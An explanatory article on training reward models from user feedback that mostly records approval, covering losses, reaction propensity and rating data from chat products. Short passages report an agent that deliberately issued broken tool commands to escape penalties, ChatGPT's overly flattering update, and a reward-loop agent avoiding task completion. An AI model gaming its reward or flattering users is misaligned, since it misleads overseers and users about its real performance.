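# Reward models trained on feedback that mostly records approval

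## How user reactions become a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a language model on people's judgments of its output. Most people can say whether they like an answer, even though nobody can write a formula for a good one, and the method turns their judgments into a number that a training algorithm can increase. In the early work, paid contractors made these judgments. Companies that run chat assistants and coding tools now also collect reactions from their own users, such as a thumbs-up, a heart, a copied paragraph, or an accepted line of code. These reactions cost almost nothing to collect, and they come from the person who asked the question. But most of the ways of collecting them pick up approval more readily than disapproval, and most responses get no reaction.

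### From judgments to a trained model

Training has two steps. Developers first fit a *reward model*, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score. It is usually a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a number. They then train the *policy*, the language model that will answer users. The policy writes responses to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. No person judges the responses in the second step, so a modest number of human judgments can steer training on any number of new responses. For the same reason, the reward model's errors directly affect the policy's training.

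*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the two steps to summarizing and to continuing a text in a given style. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended them to general requests and introduced InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked four to nine responses to each prompt. The reward model learned from rankings on about 33,000 prompts.

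Both teams subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the model they started with. A reward model has seen a limited range of responses, and its scores mean less the further a new response lies outside that range. A policy that chases the score without restraint tends to end up there. Training therefore looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

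Here $x$ is a prompt from the collection $D$, $y$ is a response, $r_\theta$ is the reward model and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from the starting model's, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that movement is penalized.

This objective has an exact solution, which Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, use as the basis of their own method:

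$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r_\theta(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The reward is in an exponent, so small errors in it can have large effects. If the reward model overrates one response by one point relative to another, then with $\beta=0.5$ the policy's odds of writing the overrated response instead of the other rise by a factor of $e^2$, about 7. With $\beta=0.1$ the factor is $e^{10}$, about 22,000. A small $\beta$ thus means strong optimization pressure. Only relative errors between responses to the same prompt matter, because an error that adds the same amount to all of them cancels when the probabilities are scaled to sum to one.

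### Pairs and single responses

The contractors' rankings break down into pairs: one prompt, two responses and a note of which one the judge preferred. The standard way to learn from pairs is the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of contests. As Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an online textbook, sets out, it gives each item a hidden strength $p_i>0$ and puts the chance that $i$ beats $j$ at $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Writing each strength as $e^{r}$ turns this into a function of the difference between two scores. If $y_c$ is the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one,

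$$P(y_c\succ y_r\mid x)=\sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c)-r_\theta(x,y_r)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

A lead of one point corresponds to winning 73% of comparisons, a lead of two points to 88%. The model leaves room for disagreement, which it needs: the contractors who labeled the InstructGPT data agreed with each other only about 73% of the time. Fitting means choosing the parameters $\theta$ that make the observed choices most likely, or equivalently minimizing

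$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c)-r_\theta(x,y_r)\big)\big].$$

The other kind of record holds a prompt, one response and a yes or a no. Write $a=1$ for yes and $a=0$ for no. The usual loss is then binary cross-entropy:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{single}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[a\log\sigma(r_\theta(x,y))+(1-a)\log\big(1-\sigma(r_\theta(x,y))\big)\big].$$

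Suppose a fraction $q$ of the records for some response carry a yes, and let $p=\sigma(r_\theta(x,y))$ be the model's output. The loss for that response is $-q\log p-(1-q)\log(1-p)$, which is lowest at $p=q$. A model with enough data and capacity therefore learns to predict how often the label is a yes. Its output estimates the chance of whatever a yes records, whether that is a correct answer or a button press.

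The two losses also differ in where the negative examples come from. Every pair includes a losing response, even if (as Lambert points out) the winner is only the better of two wrong answers. Feedback on single responses may include no negative examples, and if users don't supply any, the developers must decide what should be labeled zero.

User reactions almost always arrive in this second form because an assistant normally gives one answer, so there is no other response to pair it with. Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *UXBench*, a benchmark from Tencent and the Hong Kong Polytechnic University, object to evaluation by comparison because real users typically engage with only one response at a time. Richemond and colleagues treat a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single response as the standard case in user logs. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, a method for training on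 such labels, argue that yes-or-no signals are more abundant than preferences, and cheaper and faster to collect.

Some systems do let users compare outputs. ChatGPT has sometimes shown users two answers and asked which they prefer, and image generators commonly offer several pictures to choose from. Public "arenas" are built for such comparisons. *compar:IA* (2026) describes the French government's arena, where two anonymous models answer the same prompt side by side and the user votes for one. Users there can also react to individual messages. But most people use an assistant to get something done, not to compare models as arena visitors do.

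### What each channel can record

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons let users record approval or disapproval, but in practice most users record neither. Hong and colleagues note that pressing the button contributes almost nothing to the user's task and brings little immediate benefit. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) reports that 372 sampled users of Cider Chat, a chat assistant for programmers at Google, rated roughly 200 of about 36,000 conversation turns over nine weeks, or 0.6%. A missing rating could come from a user who got what she needed and went back to work, one who gave up, or one who stopped reading after the first line.

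A one-sided feedback channel lets users record approval but not disapproval. One example is the heart that users can leave on a message from Meta AI. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) turned these hearts into a reward by labeling every response without one as 0. The responses labeled 0 include those that users would have left unrated even with a way to record disapproval, as well as those they would have rated negatively.

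Users also react through actions they take for their own purposes, such as copying an answer to paste it elsewhere or accepting a code suggestion to save typing. Because these actions are useful in themselves, records of them can be far more plentiful than button presses. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe a code completion system that handles more than 400 million requests a day. They skip the reward model and use the reaction itself as the reward. In their simplified account, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, one that is not accepted earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is $0.75p-0.25(1-p)=p-0.25$, so the policy does best by showing one only when $p$ exceeds 0.25. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

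Counting a missing acceptance as a rejection is a guess, but a fairly reasonable one in that setting, because the suggestion appears in the middle of the programmer's work and typing past it is close to a decision. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a similar open-source setup in which the plugin reports a rejection whenever the user has not pressed Tab within ten seconds. The plugin would therefore report a rejection from a programmer who spent eleven seconds reading a good suggestion.

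The guess is much worse for copying. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* that people often copy a good answer to a factual question but rarely copy anything in open conversation, however pleased they are. If a user doesn't copy a message meant to comfort them, we learn almost nothing about whether it did. Some actions are ambiguous even when they occur. Hong and colleagues give the example of sharing a response, which a user may do because they are satisfied or because they want to complain about it.

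The last channel is what the user writes next, which leans negative, unlike the others. Hong and colleagues searched about 40,000 conversations with a Chinese assistant for signs of dissatisfaction and had a language model check the matches. Users repeated a request 10,337 times, rephrased one 4,773 times and complained outright 199 times. In the same conversations, they pressed the dislike button 65 times. A repeated or rephrased request is weaker evidence than a dislike, since people also rephrase when their first wording was poor, but such requests were far more common. Coding tools use this channel too. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that they trained Cursor's coding agent on user responses, then tracked measures including how often its edits stayed in the user's code and how often a dissatisfied message followed.

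Users stop writing when an answer settles the matter, but also when they lose patience, so the most annoyed users can be as silent as the best served ones. In a sample of about 2,000 complaints, Hong and colleagues found that more than 83% of the conversations ended immediately after the assistant's poor attempt to fix the problem.

One cautious policy is to learn nothing from silence. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) trained small language models every night on the day's successful attempts. A separate model judged which attempts had succeeded from a simulated user's reactions. It classed silence, a "hmm" or a departure without a word as unclear, and the system discarded those cases. The strictest version kept most failures out of the training data and did well for two weeks, but then slowly got worse because it had too few clear verdicts to learn from.

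### Approval as a product of two things

All this suggests a simple model of a one-sided channel, which Wang and colleagues use in their analysis. Let $s=1$ if the user is satisfied with a response and $s=0$ if not. Let $t=1$ if this is an occasion on which the user would react to a satisfying response, and $t=0$ if not. The log then contains

$$a=s\cdot t.$$

An approval appears only when both values are 1. For example, an assistant that logs copying might list the steps for resetting a home router.

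| What happens | Satisfied ($s$) | Would react if satisfied ($t$) | Log ($a$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The steps are right, and the user copies them into a message to her brother | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The steps are right, and the user follows them from the screen | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The user means to send the steps to her brother, sees that they are for a different router, and does not copy them | 0 | 1 | 0 |
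| The user tries the steps from the screen, they fail, and she closes the window | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Of the four situations, one produces a recorded reaction and the other three produce identical silent records. Wang and colleagues base their correction on estimates of how likely each silent record is to belong to each of those three.

Averaged over the users who might receive a response, the equation becomes

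$$P(a=1\mid x,y)=P(s=1\mid x,y)\cdot e(x,y),$$

where $e(x,y)$ is the *reaction propensity*, the probability that a satisfied user records approval of that response. Suppose 1,000 people receive the router instructions, 700 of them are satisfied, and one in twenty of the satisfied copies the text. The log shows 35 copies and 965 silences, and 665 of those silences come from satisfied people. Now suppose only 350 are satisfied but one in ten of them copies. The log again shows 35 copies and 965 silences. Nothing in the counts distinguishes a good response that people seldom copy from a mediocre one that they copy more often.

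A two-sided button also lets users record disapproval. As with approval, the rate of recorded disapproval is the share of users who are dissatisfied multiplied by the probability that a dissatisfied user records it. If that probability is close to zero, the button behaves much like one that records only approval.

The equation assumes that a dissatisfied user never records approval. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and mention accidental clicks as an exception, but politeness is probably a more serious one. Kongsilp tested an early version of his reaction-reading model on a user who warmly thanked the assistant for trying and said she would look on her own. The model classified her thanks as full praise, with high confidence.

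### Two separate problems

If every user truthfully reported whether each response had pleased them, training with cross-entropy would recover the true rate of satisfaction. In the actual data, dislikes go unrecorded and are mixed in with many unrecorded likes. A model can learn to exploit missing negatives. Cursor's developers at first discarded every training example in which their agent issued an invalid command to one of its tools. Those failures then carried no penalty, and the agent learned to issue broken commands deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail. The developers fixed this by putting the discarded examples back as negatives. Users' unrecorded dislikes are harder to put back, but statistical methods can partly correct for them, given suitable assumptions about who reacts and when.

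Even a perfect survey would not remove the other difficulty, which is that users can be pleased with a response that is wrong, flattering, or bad for them. OpenAI, for example, withdrew its April 2025 update to ChatGPT because the model had become too flattering. Contractors can follow instructions, and those who labeled the InstructGPT data had guidance on weighing truthfulness and possible harm, but users judge by whatever they happen to see and care about. In one of Kongsilp's experiments, the assistant handled customer service requests, and the simulated customers could see the conversation but not the database where the work was supposed to be done. The customers were satisfied and said thank you, and the model that read their reactions interpreted them correctly. Yet 80% of the attempts that the assistant then learned from were failures, and a method that recovered every silent customer's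 satisfaction would not have detected these failures.

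## Why the record is lopsided

In chat products with published figures, users give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to between 0.6% and 7% of responses. Thumbs-up are more common wherever the split is known, but the ratio ranges from nearly even to about four to one.

### Reaction rates in chat assistants

Some of the fullest public data come from BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta opened to the American public in August 2022. According to *BlenderBot 3* (2022), early visitors liked 3.4% and disliked 3.2% of the messages from the smaller of two versions, and liked 4.0% and disliked 3.0% of those from the larger. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) describes a bigger set of 227,637 conversations, which users agreed to share between August and November 2022. Users gave a thumbs-up to 2.6% of the chatbot's messages and a thumbs-down to 2.2%. 31% of users left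 at least one reaction, and 19% of conversations contained one.

*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) describes a more recent and more specialized case, a system that writes review comments on research papers. Users liked 407 comments (1.5%) and disliked 283 (1.0%). Most of the disliked comments were unhelpful, and 109 of them flagged a problem that did not exist. Users could also mark a comment as resolved, and they did this for 41% of the comments they disliked but only 24% of those they liked. A developer who took "resolved" as a sign of approval would have misread it.

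Claude's users are much more positive. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 563,612 rated interactions from October 2024 to November 2025, and 79.8% of the ratings were thumbs-up. The monthly share was lowest in December 2024, at 72.8%, and reached 83.7% in July 2025. The monthly samples are almost all the same size, about 42,857, so they don't show how often people rate. Better models may explain the rise, but so may a change in who rates and what they rate, since software development's share of the rated conversations shrank over the same period.

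| System | Thumbs-up, share of responses | Thumbs-down, share of responses | Thumbs-up per thumbs-down |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot 3, smaller version, early visitors | 3.4% | 3.2% | 1.1 |
| BlenderBot 3, larger version, early visitors | 4.0% | 3.0% | 1.3 |
| BlenderBot 3, August to November 2022 | 2.6% | 2.2% | 1.2 |
| AI reviewer of research papers | 1.5% | 1.0% | 1.4 |
| Claude, October 2024 to November 2025 | – | – | 4.0 |

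It is tempting to read the last column as a measure of how much more readily people record approval, but a surplus of thumbs-up can also arise because most responses are good. Write $e$ for the average reaction propensity of satisfied users and $d$ for the chance that a dissatisfied user records disapproval. Then

$$\frac{\text{thumbs-up}}{\text{thumbs-down}}=\frac{P(s=1)}{P(s=0)}\cdot\frac{e}{d}.$$

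Claude's four-to-one ratio of approval to disapproval could arise if 80% of responses satisfy users and everyone is equally likely to react. It could also arise if 95% satisfy users and dissatisfied users are almost five times as likely to react as satisfied ones, or if only 60% satisfy users and satisfied users are more than two and a half times as likely to react as dissatisfied ones.

BlenderBot 3's developers had crowdworkers judge 6,207 messages that users had left unrated, which allows a rough estimate of how often users rate good and bad messages. The crowdworkers called 82.5% of these messages good. Out of every 1,000 messages, users liked 26, disliked 22 and left 952 unrated, of which about 785 were good and 167 bad. If every rating was accurate, users liked 26 of 811 good messages (3%) and disliked 22 of 189 bad ones (12%). But in the data from early visitors to the smaller version,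 crowdworkers agreed with 70% of the likes and 79% of the dislikes. If users made errors at that rate throughout, bad messages were still about four times as likely to get a thumbs-down as good ones were to get a thumbs-up.

On this evidence, likes outnumbered dislikes only because good messages were much more common than bad ones. The calculation substitutes crowdworkers' judgments of quality for users' satisfaction, and the two are different. BlenderBot 3 also attracted people who wanted to test it, and about a quarter of the conversations were adversarial. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that every feedback button under-records disapproval.

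### Ratings, reviews and sales

Outside AI, researchers have compared the opinions people volunteer with those they give when asked. Marlin and Zemel (2009), in *Collaborative Prediction and Ranking with Non-Random Missing Data*, used ratings from Yahoo's internet radio service, where users normally chose which songs to rate. For comparison, 5,400 users also rated ten songs each that the researchers had drawn at random from a pool of 1,000. About half of the ratings for the random songs were the lowest possible score, and high scores were far rarer than among the songs users had chosen. Most users said in a survey that their opinion of a song affected whether they rated it.

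People seldom play music they expect to hate, and they rate some of the songs they do play but not others. Only choosing what to rate has a close counterpart in a chat assistant, where users see the response whether or not they will like it. The gap between volunteered and solicited opinion should therefore be smaller for chat than for songs, though nobody can tell how much smaller from the song ratings alone.

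Product reviews show the same two kinds of selection. Products on Amazon typically have many five-star ratings, fewer one-star ratings, and little in between, so the distribution is shaped like a J. In *Overcoming the J-Shaped Distribution of Product Reviews*, Hu, Zhang and Pavlou (2009) attribute this partly to who buys a product, since buyers expected to like it, and partly to buyers with moderate views being less likely to post reviews. When they asked a whole group of people to rate the same product, the ratings clustered around the middle. Reviews therefore overrepresent both delight and anger, and their average can be quite inaccurate even if every reviewer is honest.

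On eBay, the negative end of the J-shaped rating distribution almost disappears. Resnick and Zeckhauser (2002), in *Trust Among Strangers in Internet Transactions*, found that buyers left feedback on more than half of their purchases and that about 99% of it was positive. Dellarocas and Wood (2008), in *The Sound of Silence in Online Feedback*, estimated what the remaining buyers thought. Buyers and sellers could each comment on the other, so a sale could draw comments from both, one or neither. The study used the relative frequency of these patterns to infer when people choose to stay silent. Its estimates confirmed that satisfied traders were more likely to post than dissatisfied ones, and that the risk of a bad transaction was considerably higher than the public record implied.

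In *The Limits of Reputation in Platform Markets*, Nosko and Tadelis (2015) took a simpler approach. They divided a seller's positive comments by the seller's total sales, while eBay's usual score divided them by total comments. Suppose two sellers have made 100 sales each and received one complaint each, but one has 79 positive comments and the other 39. The usual score barely separates them, at 99% and 98%, while the new score puts them at 79% and 39%. The new score was a useful measure of quality. Buyers who dealt with low-scoring sellers were less likely to return to eBay, and buyers returned more in an experiment that favored high-scoring sellers in search results.

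Counting silence against a seller worked because most satisfied buyers commented, so silence was unusual and suggested dissatisfaction. The method also averaged over many sales by the same seller, which evened out differences between buyers. A single chat response has one reader, who would most likely stay silent whether or not they liked it.

### People who teach by reward

The closest older parallel to training on user reactions is research in which people teach a software agent by rewarding and punishing it. In *Teachable Robots* (Thomaz and Breazeal, 2008), people trained a simulated robot to bake a cake by sending it positive or negative reward as it worked. They gave more positive than negative reward, even early in training, when the robot was getting most things wrong. One reason was that they used reward to encourage the robot and steer it toward what it should do next, as well as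 to judge what it had just done.

Something similar happens in chat. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) examined praise in conversations from a public site for comparing models. Many of the prompts that led to praise were attempts to get the model past its safety training, and users praised the model to encourage it to continue. A reward model that treated this praise as a sign of quality would learn to reward the wrong responses.

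Too much positive reward can also harm learning directly. *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2015) analyzes agents that plan to maximize the total reward they expect, with a reward $t$ steps away discounted by a factor of $\gamma^t$. If a teacher is generous with positive reward, an agent may find a loop of behavior that earns positive reward on average. The agent then has an incentive never to finish the task, because finishing would end the reward.

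For example, suppose that going in circles earns 0.5 per step, while heading straight for the goal earns 1 per step for ten steps and then nothing. With $\gamma=0.99$, the loop is worth $0.5/(1-0.99)=50$ and the direct route about 9.6. With $\gamma=0.5$, the loop is worth 1 and the direct route about 2. Heavy discounting removes the incentive to circle, but it also makes the agent nearly ignore rewards more than a few steps away. Knox and Stone found that letting the task continue after the goal also removed this incentive, because success no longer ended the agent's chance to earn reward.

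The training objective described earlier avoids this problem because it scores one response at a time. The problem could return in a system that learned from whole conversations and received a reward for each message, because the longest conversations would then tend to receive the most total reward.

Teachers differ in what they mean by silence. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Behaviors via Human-Delivered Discrete Feedback*, studied people training a virtual dog with rewards and punishments. Some rewarded correct actions and did nothing after wrong ones, so their silence meant "wrong", while others punished mistakes and did nothing after correct actions, so their silence meant "right". The researchers' algorithm estimated which habit a trainer had and interpreted the silences accordingly. It learned from fewer pieces of feedback than methods that ignored silence.

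The algorithm relies on Bayes' rule. When nothing is recorded, the odds that the action was right change by a factor of

$$\frac{P(\text{silence}\mid\text{right})}{P(\text{silence}\mid\text{wrong})}=\frac{1-e}{1-d},$$

where $e$ is now the chance that the trainer rewards a right action and $d$ the chance that she punishes a wrong one. A trainer who rewards 80% of right actions and punishes 10% of wrong ones gives a factor of $0.2/0.9$, or 0.22, which is strong evidence of a mistake. For BlenderBot 3, the rough rates of 3% and 12% give a factor of about 1.1, so an unrated message was very slightly more likely to be good than the average message. If two in a thousand satisfied users leave a heart and dissatisfied users have no way to respond, the factor is 0.998. Silence from an attentive trainer says a good deal, while silence from someone who almost never reacts says next to nothing.

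### Where the asymmetry comes from

The most obvious cause is a feedback channel that only lets users record approval, such as Meta AI's heart. Adding a button for disapproval removes this cause, but designers can still make one reaction more work than the other. In BlenderBot 3, for instance, pressing thumbs-down opened a menu of possible reasons, while a thumbs-up needed no explanation. Feedback was still split almost evenly between the two, which suggests that the extra step did not deter many users.

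Both buttons also depend on people choosing to use them. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback by Design*, draw on research in social and organizational psychology suggesting that people give feedback when they expect the benefit to outweigh the effort and the social drawbacks. They interviewed 16 regular users of chat assistants and identified four barriers to good feedback, which they call common ground, verifiability, communication and informativeness. Verifiability probably matters most for the balance between approval and disapproval. A user who cannot check a fluent but wrong answer has no reason to dislike it, whereas the user of a paper-reviewing tool often knows the paper well enough to see that a criticism is mistaken.

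The same team then built an interface with six aids meant to lower the barriers and had 20 people complete tasks with it and with ordinary ChatGPT. The participants gave more and better feedback with the aids, so the low reaction rates are partly a result of how the products are designed.

Users choose which conversations to rate, so rated conversations are a poor guide to the rest. *Working with AI* (2025), a Microsoft study, uses two samples of about 100,000 Bing Copilot conversations each, one from all conversations in the United States and one from those in which the user gave at least one thumbs-up or thumbs-down. It uses the ratings only to measure success and bases most of its analysis on the general sample because of the potential for strong selection bias. Sharma, McCain and colleagues suspect that Claude's users rate conversations that are notably good or notably bad, which would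 produce something like the J-shaped distribution of product reviews.

Asking people why they rate still leaves out those who don't. *Constraining Participation* (2024), for example, surveyed ChatGPT users about the feedback buttons but included only those who had submitted feedback. Privacy could be one reason people don't rate. When Claude's users click thumbs up or thumbs down, they share the conversation up to that point with Anthropic, which keeps it longer than ordinary conversations. Someone who has been discussing an illness may therefore decide not to rate the advice, whether it was good or bad.

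On eBay, a buyer who complained about a seller risked a complaint in return. Resnick and Zeckhauser found that buyers' and sellers' comments were highly correlated, which suggests that traders answered praise with praise and complaints with complaints. A buyer with a fair grievance could stay silent to protect her own record. In 2008 eBay stopped sellers from leaving negative feedback for buyers. A chat assistant cannot give its user a bad rating, so fear of retaliation should have little effect on the feedback users give it.

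Courtesy may still play a part. *Reading Between the Lines* starts from a 1990s theory that people unconsciously apply social norms to computers, and predicts that conversational tools will strengthen the effect. Han and colleagues found that Meta AI users, who put a heart on roughly 0.1% of messages, often used it to close a conversation warmly. The hearts clustered in conversations about personal writing, recommendations and bonding with the AI. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) similarly describes written thanks to ChatGPT as short messages that often come at the end of a successful exchange.

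Users who react to a message as a way of saying goodbye tend to choose the wrong message. Suppose an assistant finds the error in a user's spreadsheet in its third response, explains the fix in its fourth and says "You're welcome, good luck with the report!" in its fifth. If the user puts a heart on the fifth, the log records approval for the pleasantry and no feedback on the two responses that solved the problem.

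Dissatisfied users can also leave, which removes the dislikes they might have recorded later. Most of the users in Hong and colleagues' sample of complaints left. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* found that expressed frustration was among the strongest predictors that a user would stop engaging.

The effect extends beyond a single conversation. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Google programmers who did not return in the following four weeks had written more negative messages than those who did, although the correlation was weak (0.15). Han and colleagues found that new Meta AI users whose share of thumbs-down on the first day was 10 percentage points higher had 7% lower odds of still being active in the second week.

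When dissatisfied users leave, the remaining users are also more satisfied on average. If 80 of a product's 100 users are satisfied and half of the other 20 leave, the satisfaction rate rises from 80% to 89%, even though the product has not changed. Ratings can therefore rise because a product drives away its critics, and this rise looks the same in the ratings as one caused by an improvement.

### Written replies can lean the other way

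Users' written messages often do not lean toward approval, so a general inclination to express approval does not fully explain the lopsided record. In *Reading Between the Lines*, a language model classified the tone of programmers' follow-up messages. About 7% of all user messages were negative follow-ups and 1% were positive ones. About 0.2% of messages were extremely negative and 0.03% were extremely positive. In the conversations from public chat logs that researchers labeled by hand for *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024), only 9 of 101 pieces of feedback were positive.

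The likely explanation is that a user who writes that the code still fails gets another attempt, while one who writes that it works gets only a polite reply she has no use for. Chen, Gul and colleagues (2024), in *Retrospective Learning from Interactions*, note that a satisfied user may move on to her next objective, while a dissatisfied one is likely to rephrase the request or show frustration. Clicking the thumbs-down button doesn't prompt another attempt, so a user who wants her problem fixed will write another message instead. The Google data fit this account, since conversations with a negative tone lasted about ten turns, compared with six for positive ones and four for neutral ones.

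The largest study of follow-up messages seems to contradict all this. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues used automated classifiers on a representative sample of conversations. According to a summary in eDiscovery Today's *Briefing Document Overview* (2025), positive follow-ups were more than four times as common as negative ones by mid-2025. The ratio was about seven to one for conversations in which users expressed themselves and about two to one for technical help.

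Different users and topics account for part of the disagreement. Technical help had one of the lowest ratios in the ChatGPT data, and the Google programmers asked almost entirely for technical help. The measurement is also unreliable. Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a critique of the study, points out that when human annotators judged the quality of the same interactions, their agreement was close to chance (a kappa of 0.13, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

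The ratio of approval to disapproval depends heavily on how one counts a user who goes straight on to the next request. In the Google data, about 75% of messages were neutral follow-ups. If these count as approval, approval outnumbers disapproval by about eleven to one, but if they are left out, disapproval outnumbers approval by seven to one. The instructions that Chen and colleagues gave their labeling model show how much room there is for choice. They listed moving on to the next stage as a sign of positive feedback, but also told the model to lean towards negative when a message sounds neutral.

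Written feedback also has gaps. About a third of the Google programmers' conversations consisted of a single prompt, with no later message in which the programmer could praise or complain.

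## What a reward model learns when silence counts as dislike

The simplest way to train on one-sided feedback is to label a response 1 if it drew a reaction and 0 otherwise, then fit the reward model with cross-entropy as if the zeros were dislikes. Most of the zeros are wrong, because most satisfied users stay silent too. The model's scores can still rank responses correctly, depending on what makes users more or less likely to react.

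### Mostly wrong labels

Suppose an assistant gives 10,000 responses, 7,000 of them satisfy the user, and 2% of satisfied users record their approval. The log then contains 140 approvals, labeled 1, and 9,860 silences, labeled 0. Of the silences, 3,000 come from dissatisfied users and 6,860 from satisfied ones, so about 70% of the zeros are false. Every 1 is correct, but only 3,140 of the 10,000 labels match what the user thought.

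A model trained with cross-entropy learns how often the label is 1. Write $\mu(x,y)$ for $P(s=1\mid x,y)$, the share of users whom a response satisfies, and $e(x,y)$ for the reaction propensity as before. An ideal model then outputs

$$p(x,y)=\mu(x,y)\,e(x,y).$$

In the example, the average output is 1.4%, while average satisfaction is 70%. The 1.4% is exactly right as a forecast of reactions, but it is ambiguous as a reward because a policy can increase it either by pleasing more users or by getting more of the pleased users to react.

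### When all satisfied users are equally likely to react

If the propensity (the chance that a satisfied user records approval) is 2% for every response, a response that satisfies 90% of users scores 1.8% and one that satisfies 60% scores 1.2%. No response can score above 2%. The scores are far too low, but they still rank the responses correctly.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a reward model only has to rank responses correctly, so the log-odds from an ordinary classifier trained on single responses can serve as a reward. Correct ranking is enough when the system generates several responses and keeps the one with the highest score. Under the objective with a KL penalty, the gaps between scores also matter, because the optimal policy weights each response by the exponential of its scaled reward.

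Missing reactions change those gaps. Suppose one response satisfies 99.9% of users and another satisfies 99%. If the reward is the log-odds of satisfaction and $\beta=1$, training multiplies the policy's odds of writing the better response rather than the other by about 10. If the reward is instead the log-odds of a reaction, and 1.998% and 1.98% of users react, training multiplies those odds by about 1.01.

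The smaller factor may be the better one. In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) use the same two percentages in an example and argue that a person would barely notice the difference and that a reward model probably cannot measure it. They want the policy to write what the starting model would write, given that the response is good. By Bayes' rule, this means multiplying each response's probability under the starting model by the probability that the response is good, so the reward should be the logarithm of the second probability.

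When reactions are rare, the log-odds of a reaction are almost the same as its log-probability, which is $\log\mu+\log e$. If the propensity $e$ is constant, $\log e$ has no effect on the policy, so the simple method happens to give a reward close to the one that Wang, Nagpal and colleagues recommend.

Counting silence as dislike gives the reward model a noisier signal. Suppose a developer wants to tell a response that satisfies 80% of users from one that satisfies 70%. If everyone reported honestly, about 150 users per response would make the difference twice its standard error. If only 2% of satisfied users give approval, the developer has to tell an approval rate of 1.6% from one of 1.4%, which takes about 30,000 users per response. The extra silences do little to help, because when positive examples are rare, the error in a fitted model shrinks with the square root of the number of positives,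 however many negatives there are. Wang, Zhang and Wang (2021) proved this in *Nonuniform Negative Sampling and Log Odds Correction with Rare Events Data*.

### When the propensity depends on the prompt or the user

People copy answers to factual questions more readily than they copy comforting messages. Suppose 5% of the users satisfied by a recipe react to it, and 0.5% of the users comforted by a message do. A mediocre recipe that satisfies half of its readers then scores 2.5%, while a message that comforts 95% of its readers scores about 0.5%.

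This comparison between the two responses is meaningless, but the policy never has to choose between them. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), which introduced a way to train a policy on preferences without a separate reward model, proves that adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change the optimal policy. Here that amount is $\log e(x)$. It cancels exactly if the reward is the log-probability of a reaction, and almost exactly if the reward is the log-odds and reactions are rare.

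The cancellation works only if the model has learned how readily users react to each kind of prompt. Logs usually contain one response per prompt, so the model has to learn which response features people like by comparing responses to different prompts, and it can wrongly attribute the effect of a prompt to the response.

Suppose a log has equal numbers of personal conversations and factual questions. Satisfied users react 4% of the time in personal conversations and 0.5% of the time in factual ones. In both, a plain response satisfies 80% of users and an effusive one 70%. But the assistant was effusive in 90% of the personal conversations and only 10% of the factual ones.

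| | Reactions to plain responses | Reactions to effusive responses |
|---|---|---|
| Personal conversations | 3.2% | 2.8% |
| Factual questions | 0.40% | 0.35% |
| Both together | 0.68% | 2.56% |

Plain responses do better than effusive ones in each row that covers a single kind of prompt, but a model that had learned to judge only tone would score effusive responses nearly four times as high. This is an example of Simpson's paradox. A large language model can easily tell a personal conversation from a factual question, so it would probably avoid this mistake. Smaller differences in propensity are harder to learn from a few thousand approvals, such as those between neighboring topics or between the start and end of a conversation.

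Training on unpaired responses does not in itself reduce a reward model's accuracy much. Han and colleagues took a public data set of preferred and rejected responses, randomly discarded one response from each pair and labeled the rest 1 or 0. A reward model trained on these single labels was only 3% less accurate at picking the preferred response than one trained on the full pairs, and the gap narrowed as the data grew. However, every response in that experiment had a true label, so there were no differences in propensity that could bias the model.

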